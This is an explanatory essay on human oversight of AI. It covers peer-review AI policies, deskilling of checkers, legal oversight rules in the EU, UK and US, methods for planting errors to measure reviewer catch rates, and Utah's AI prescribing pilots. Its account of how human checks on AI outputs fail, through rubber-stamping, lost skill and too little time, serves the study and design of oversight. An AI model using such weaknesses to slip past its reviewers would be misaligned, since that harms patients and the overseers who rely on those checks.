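Conferences have tried to set rules that separate help from authorship. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied two policies at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points for the review or draft the review.

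Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. Reasons included heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. Among papers and reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, the policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Because so many reviewers ignored the rules, this result shows the effect of the policies, not of AI itself.

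Whether a writer is still the author depends more on how much thought the AI's suggestions require than on how many the writer accepts. A writer can accept 30 spelling corrections and still be the author, but may not be after accepting one new conclusion. The AI at ICLR 2025 might ask a reviewer to explain why an assumption was a problem. To follow that comment, the reviewer had to work out the reason and write it down, so even a reviewer who followed every comment would have written the review. If the AI had supplied the reason in a finished sentence, the reviewer could have accepted it with a click.

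AI that only comments on people's writing may lead them to use AI as an author later. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose half of 31,020 papers posted online and emailed their authors AI comments. The comments led to about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers over the next month, an increase of 12.55%. The researchers then followed authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI. A detection tool estimated that AI had written 15.0% of the text in abstracts from the next year by those who had received comments, compared with 14.2% for the others. The difference is small and such tools are unreliable, but because the papers were chosen at random, the only systematic difference between the groups was a single email.

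## Whether checkers keep the skill to check

Most doctors who check AI drafts today learned their job by writing prescriptions and letters themselves. Checking drafts relies on that skill but gives them less practice at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. The argument has five steps:

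1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which tend to be the easy ones.
2. The operator stays to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong and may call for unusual actions.
4. People gain and keep that skill by doing the ordinary work. Physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need.
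5. Automation therefore takes away the practice that operators need for the job they still have.

Former manual operators still had their old skills when they began watching automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Following a computer's advice doesn't replace the lost practice, because the operator no longer works out what to do. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the most spending on training.

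A doctor who checks drafts reads every one, whereas someone monitoring an industrial plant may see nothing happen for hours. Working out whether each draft is right could give the doctor some practice, but only skimming them gives very little.

Using AI as a critic seems to avoid the loss of checking skill from the start, because people keep doing the ordinary work themselves. The evidence for this comes mainly from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, and the best-known evidence against it comes from colonoscopy in Poland.

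### Fewer red alerts at Penda

Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which AI Consult's first comment on any part of a clinician's record was a red alert, which usually means that the clinician's first version had a serious gap. Over the 11 weeks of the 2025 study, this share fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those for whom the tool ran silently. The same AI reviewed both groups' records, so changes to its instructions can't easily explain the difference.

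Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Red alerts for patient histories alone also fell, so the improvement did not come only from better histories leading to better treatment plans. The alerts were also somewhat related to the quality of care. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For tests, the error rate was almost the same whatever the alert's colour.

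Another possibility is that clinicians learned what to enter to avoid the tool's alerts. They could avoid some red alerts by typing in a temperature, for example, and Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved alerts gave them a reason to do so. Language models that rated the visits found a 19% to 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledged that the difference might be because a language model had also evaluated the clinicians' notes during the visits.

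Longer notes alone probably don't explain the fall in red alerts. The typical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters in the AI group, but it also grew from about 400 to 490 in the other group, where red alerts didn't become less common.

Adapting to the tool can also be a form of learning. A clinician who starts taking every patient's temperature to avoid an alert is giving better care, and has learned something if the habit lasts without the tool. Penda could test whether such habits last by hiding the alerts from clinicians who are used to them and counting how many they would have triggered. The study didn't do this, so it doesn't show what clinicians would do unaided. It does provide some evidence against the "safety net" effect, since clinicians who had become careless should have triggered more red alerts over time.

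### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the live picture. After that, the centres did colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

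| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. Doctors may have hurried, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was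 unknown in more than a third of cases.

Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI.

The results with the AI on are also hard to interpret. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. In this study, doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than before they had it, though chance could explain the difference. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. A loss of skill could have done the same, if the AI made up for only part of it.

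If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, because they had decades of experience and still did nearly half their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Bainbridge's proposed remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, but the Polish doctors had far more unaided practice than that. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now", and that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

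It is also doubtful whether marking growths on a live picture counts as criticism. The marks appear while the doctor is still searching, so the system fits neither design. The same is true of radiology software that shows its marks from the start. The study is therefore weak evidence against a critic that waits, as the AI did in GEMINI. But it shows a limit to the claim that people keep their skills because they go on doing the work. Although the doctors still steered the camera and decided what to remove, their skill at searching, which the AI helped with, may have suffered.

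### What people learn when AI does the work

The most relevant experiments for the author design test people without AI after they have used it to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

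The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers in the other group had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

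Results varied greatly with how people used the AI:

| How programmers used the AI | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% |
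| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable may have asked better questions. Still, the bottom row is a problem for the critic design, because those four programmers used the AI partly as a critic and had the lowest scores. Shen and Tamkin observed that they relied on it to solve problems rather than to clarify their own understanding. A critic that also supplies the fix can deprive people of practice in working out what went wrong.

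Larger experiments have found similar effects on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, some people practised fractions with an AI that already had the answers, then lost access to it without warning. They solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

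In the fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no access. Access to an AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so these people were probably better or more motivated from the start. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

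AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and their unaided essays were better too.

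Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. Only 9% of users, or about seven students, had it do the work for them. Their first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided.

Different goals may help explain why the students learned more with AI and the programmers learned less. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible. A doctor clearing a queue of drafts between patients is more like the programmers.

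Making help easier to get may add to the problem, and when AI is the author, checkers get a draft without asking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it.

### Newcomers and the effects over years

The experiments on learning lasted from 15 minutes to about a week, and the studies at Penda and in Poland covered a few months. None of them can show whether small losses add up over a career, or whether people recover quickly once they work unaided again. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show how people would have performed even a day later.

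The few studies with longer records are inconclusive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite international contests. The strongest programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or their other training may make up for any harm. Because the study was observational, its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

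Newcomers could be affected more than experienced workers. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. Senior lawyers did better unaided after using the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. An experienced lawyer can compare the AI's draft with what they would have written and notice what it does better, whereas a beginner may have nothing to compare it with.

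School students who practise with AI can end up doing worse without it than if they had never had it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version of the AI that acted more like a tutor did less harm.

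*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but show only what they do with AI, not what they can do without it. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

No study described here followed doctors or programmers who had relied on AI drafts since the start of their training. Most of the radiologists, doctors and programmers whose catch rates appear in earlier sections learned their work before such tools were common. If Bainbridge was right about the plants, their successors may catch fewer errors, unless employers pay for the unaided practice that the work used to provide.

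## What makes human oversight meaningful

Human oversight is meaningful only if the person checking understands the work and the AI's usual mistakes, and has the information the decision depends on, enough time to consider it, and the authority to change it. They must also correct wrong outcomes in practice while mostly leaving right ones alone.

A doctor's signature can meet none of these conditions and still satisfy a rule that a doctor must review every prescription. Suppose a doctor covering for a colleague has ten minutes to approve 40 AI-drafted prescriptions. One is for a patient with kidney failure and prescribes naproxen, a painkiller that can further damage failing kidneys. The doctor signs it, and the clinic's records show that a licensed doctor reviewed and approved it.

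| Condition | What this doctor has |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody has told them that the software ignores kidney tests |
| Information | The screen shows the draft without the test results |
| Time | 15 seconds per prescription |
| Authority | Only the absent colleague may change a patient's treatment |
| Effect | They have approved every draft so far, including the wrong ones |

Improving one condition may achieve nothing while another is missing. The doctor still couldn't see the test results if they had an hour instead of ten minutes. Even if the results were on the screen, the doctor would have to reach the colleague before changing the drug.

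Reviewers can run out of time even if nobody decides to weaken oversight. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that reviewers can check work properly only if they have at least as much time as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If a careful check takes three minutes, the doctor's 40 prescriptions need two hours. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

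Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' time delays the problem by 2.6 years. Naito's formula is an untested hypothesis about institutions, meant for fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A hospital has more control over its caseload, so it may keep up, though patients who use AI to write longer and more frequent messages could make that harder.

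### The argument for the critic design

The case for having people do the work while an AI criticises it rests on four claims:

1. Oversight requires a judgment that doesn't depend on the AI's.
2. A person who does the work has to form such a judgment.
3. A person who reviews a draft may not form one.
4. An AI critic catches errors without replacing the person's judgment.

An overseer who only repeats the AI's answer adds nothing, so some independence is necessary. The checker needs something outside the AI to compare its answer with, but this needn't be a complete second opinion. A pharmacist can check a dose against a published limit without deciding how they would have treated the patient, and Sumner could run the tests from the old version of Bun on the new one. In diagnosis, the doctor's own opinion is often the main thing available for comparison, because no table lists the right answer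 for a patient with vague pains.

When a person does the work and an AI critiques it, the person is likely to make an independent judgment, though not necessarily a careful one. A doctor has to fill in a prescription before signing it, which usually takes some thought. But doctors also copy last month's prescription, or choose the usual drug out of habit at the end of a long shift. An AI critic might even encourage this if doctors expect it to catch their mistakes.

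The claim about drafts has more evidence. Primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, and oncologists who edited drafts ended up with text close to the AI's version. Yet some reviewers do have independent knowledge, such as doctors who check an AI scribe's note of their own consultation. A hospital can also make reviewers form an independent judgment by having them record an answer before they see the draft, though this uses up much of the time saved.

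How many more errors a critic helps catch depends on how people respond to it. Arbitrators in the AIMS breast screening study overruled about three-quarters of the AI's correct recalls for cancers that the original screening had missed. They had the authority to do so, often for sensible reasons, but an overseer who regularly rejects correct warnings does poorly on the last condition, which is that oversight has a real effect on wrong outcomes. A critic can also replace a person's judgment if it offers a finished correction that they accept with one click.

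Even if all four claims are true, they show only that the critic design protects human judgment, not that patients do better. In the prescription example, an AI that was wrong 4% of the time left about 45 errors per 1,000 prescriptions as a critic and 31 as an author. A hospital that insisted that humans write prescriptions would accept 14 more wrong ones per 1,000, some of which could be fatal. The harm could be greater still where doctors are scarce and the alternative to an AI's prescription is no treatment.

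Naito replies to this kind of objection that the number of serious failures matters more than the error rate. If an AI halves the error rate but triples the volume of work, errors rise by 50%. This is a good reply for patent offices, but a weaker one for a hospital that treats the same patients either way.

A better reply is that somebody has to know the AI's error rate. If a software update raised it from 4% to 12%, reviewers who had stopped forming their own opinions might not notice. The hospital therefore needs some independent human judgments, but it could get them from a sample of cases instead of having people write every prescription.

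### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and some software used in hiring and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

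These duties cover knowledge, information and authority fairly well, but Article 14 doesn't mention time or set a test of whether overseers catch errors. The awareness requirement is also modest, since teaching students about automation errors reduced only commission errors in Skitka's second flight experiment.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether making developers responsible for awareness of automation bias is enough. The bias also depends on the workplace, and a developer can't control how many drafts a hospital gives each doctor to check. A separate article of the Act could partly fill this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support.

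Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgments in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. These people would still know that the AI had reported a match, which could influence their judgments. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

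None of these duties applies yet. According to *Article 6* in an online edition of the Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU fast-tracked the delay, which took effect six days before that deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

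The Act may treat the two designs differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a developer can't remove a system from the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to check it. So an AI author used for one of the listed purposes would normally remain high-risk however many people reviewed its work. But the Act exempts some software that improves the result of a completed human activity, and the draft's examples include systems that flag errors or contradictions in finished work.

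The exemption favours critics that give limited feedback. If an official refuses someone a benefit, software that points out two conflicting dates in the refusal letter would probably qualify, but software that works out that the applicant was entitled to the money probably wouldn't. The draft excludes systems that offer a substantially different solution or change a person's rights or economic position. A differential critic, which compares its own answer with the person's, would therefore have more trouble qualifying than a simple proofreader, although it might catch more serious mistakes.

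Article 14 also wouldn't apply to exempt critics, even though people can trust work too much when a critic flags no problems. The exemption doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, so most software that reads medical images wouldn't qualify. The guidelines are still a draft, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many developers expect.

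#### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to human intervention. Under European regulators' guidance, a token human gesture doesn't count as involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

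Under the critic design, a person decides before the AI comments, so the decision is unlikely to be solely automated. Under the author design, whether the decision is solely automated depends much more on what the reviewer does. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By similar reasoning, an AI's recommendations might count as decisions if officials approve nearly all of them. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but White & Case notes that these are not yet law.

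The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The Act permits such decisions more widely than before, provided that people can contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data. An organisation whose staff approve decisions without reviewing them could therefore be making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

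#### Medical advice software in the United States

American law deals with this question mainly by deciding which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from that category. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images isn't eligible.

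A program that drafts a prescription and explains its reasons might qualify for this exemption, and so might one that criticises a doctor's prescription, because the exemption doesn't depend on whether the doctor or the software writes first. It requires that a doctor could check the software's reasons, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors have time to check them or that they catch errors when they do.

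### Oversight rules and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies and found that they generally assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people often couldn't. Such policies can also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. A government can answer complaints about a poor system by pointing to the official who approves its decisions, without explaining why it uses the system.

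In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly called it a mistake to treat human oversight as a "panacea". Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

Green's test would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the AI, and that organisation usually has the best access to the evidence. The test could also delay systems that would do better than the officials they assist, since nobody demands similar evidence before letting an official decide alone. A fair version would compare how well the proposed arrangement works with how well people currently do the job.

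A weak overseer can also end up taking the blame for an automated system's failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

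The doctor who signed for naproxen is in a similar position. An inquiry could correctly find that they approved a dangerous drug but give less attention to the clinic that allowed 15 seconds per prescription and hid the test results. The critic design doesn't remove this risk, because if a doctor overrides 30 useless warnings and then a correct one, the software records that override.

Holding the doctor fully responsible may not even make them more careful. In Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 96 Chinese doctors diagnosed ten written cases. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the two differed. The researchers randomly assigned them to different rules about who was responsible for the result, the doctor or the AI's developers:

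| Responsibility rule | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Doctor and developers equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic", with reminders when doctor and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic rule raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference. Under equal responsibility, the doctors' accuracy was lower, though chance could explain the drop, and their confidence was clearly less well matched to their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made the doctors feel less personally accountable, but they didn't measure this.

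Doctors under the equal rule and those under the dynamic rule both revised their answers more often than the others. Since the groups' first diagnoses were similarly accurate, the difference probably came from which answers they revised. So frequent revision is poor evidence of good oversight.

The experiment had only 24 doctors in each group, and none treated a real patient or risked a real lawsuit. Accountability did reduce students' errors in the earlier research on automation bias, so responsibility may matter more when somebody will check the answers. Reminders could also lose their effect as doctors get used to them. Still, a prompt that appears only when the doctor and the AI disagree adds little work, and it directs attention to cases where at least one of them is wrong.

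### How to measure oversight

An organisation can find out whether its overseers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital that uses AI drafts could make such tests routine:

1. Collect errors that the AI has made before, including rare and dangerous ones.
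2. Put similar errors into a small number of drafts in the doctors' normal queue.
3. Have the software block these drafts from reaching patients, even if a doctor approves them.
4. Tell the doctor straight away whether they caught the error.
5. Calculate the catch rate for each kind of error.

The hospital would need time to measure catch rates precisely, because small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If doctors catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%. Planting errors faster would produce a result sooner, but it would make errors more common than usual, and people find common targets more easily. It makes sense to combine results across many doctors and to use them to improve the system before using them to judge individuals.

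When the AI is a critic, the hospital needs different tests of oversight. It could add a correct flag to an old case with a known error and see whether the doctor acts on it, then add a false flag to a sound case and see whether the doctor rejects it. It could also leave a known error unflagged to find out how much doctors rely on the absence of a flag.

Records of ordinary work are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and each changes 50. One clinic corrects 40 of the wrong drafts, while the other corrects five and alters 45 that were fine. Both have a change rate of 5%. Someone has to examine samples of both the changed and unchanged drafts to tell the clinics apart. A hospital that rewarded a high change rate would probably get many pointless edits.

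A short review time is stronger evidence of poor checking than a long one is of good checking. Reading a 160-word draft takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary pace, so a doctor who approves it in five seconds hasn't read it properly. A doctor who takes two minutes may have read it closely or been interrupted.

Blind samples can measure how often the doctors and the AI are each wrong, which the other tests can't. In one case out of 50, the software could hide the AI's draft and have the doctor write the prescription unaided. Another doctor would then assess both versions without knowing which was which. Over time the hospital would learn both error rates, which it needs to estimate the break-even point between the two designs. The doctors would also get a little of the unaided practice that helps them keep their skills. The samples would take up about 2% of the time that the AI saves, plus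 the time of the doctors who compare the answers.

### The prescribing pilot in Utah

Utah is testing how far a state can reduce human review of an AI author. A company called Nolla Health offers adults an app that prescribes acne treatments for the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from a set of preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, and physicians review less as it grows:

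| Stage | What the physician reviews | Can the review stop a wrong prescription before it is issued? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, in advance | Yes |
| Second stage, covering 500 patients | Prescriptions already issued, daily | No |
| After that | A weekly sample of prescriptions already issued | No |

Only the first stage is fully an author design, in which a person checks each piece of work before it takes effect. In later stages, the AI's decision is final when the patient receives it. A physician can still contact a patient about a mistake, but by the third stage no physician will review most patients' prescriptions. The remaining oversight is mainly of the system, and it can be meaningful if the reviewers find the system's faults and can get them fixed.

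The first two stages would probably reveal a common fault but could miss a rare one. A fault that affected one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of not appearing among the second stage's 500. These are the chances of missing the fault if the physicians notice it whenever it appears. If they catch only 30% of errors, as in the prescription example, the chance of missing it throughout the second stage rises from 8% to 47%.

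Physicians checking weekly samples could take a long time to find the same fault. If they checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure) and caught every error, they would find it after about 11 weeks on average. If they caught 30% of errors, it would take about 34 weeks, most of the pilot's year. Utah could plant errors to learn which of these catch rates is closer to the truth.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but a clinician who sees a reasonable recommendation first may agree with it even if they would have chosen something else. The figure would be more informative if clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation. The pilot could test this with little extra effort in its first stage, which involves only 100 patients.

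Lighter oversight is more reasonable here than for heart drugs. A poor choice of acne cream is more likely to irritate the skin than to cause lasting harm, and the limited list of treatments rules out many dangerous mistakes. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, also argues that the service will reach people who would otherwise go without care. If that is true, it is fair to compare the AI with no prescription for some patients.

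Utah hasn't settled who would be responsible for a serious mistake, but it hasn't put all the responsibility on the reviewing physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief only from specified state rules and states that it isn't an endorsement. Apart from that relief, users who are physically harmed can still seek legal remedies from the company. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The Cures Act exemption covers recommendations to health professionals, so it would be hard to apply once the AI prescribes by itself.

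In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI handles more dangerous drugs. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can renew that class by itself. They then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

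The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. The board also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that the board wanted the pilot stopped. Its argument is strongest for drugs that need regular monitoring. It is weaker if busy doctors already approve many refills without reassessing the patient, because the AI would then be replacing a routine approval.

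The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. This sensibly directs human attention to cases where the AI detects a problem, but the AI won't pass on a case that it wrongly classifies as simple. If it never asks about a patient's new dizziness, the record will contain no conflict, and the patient may not know that they have reason to ask for a physician.
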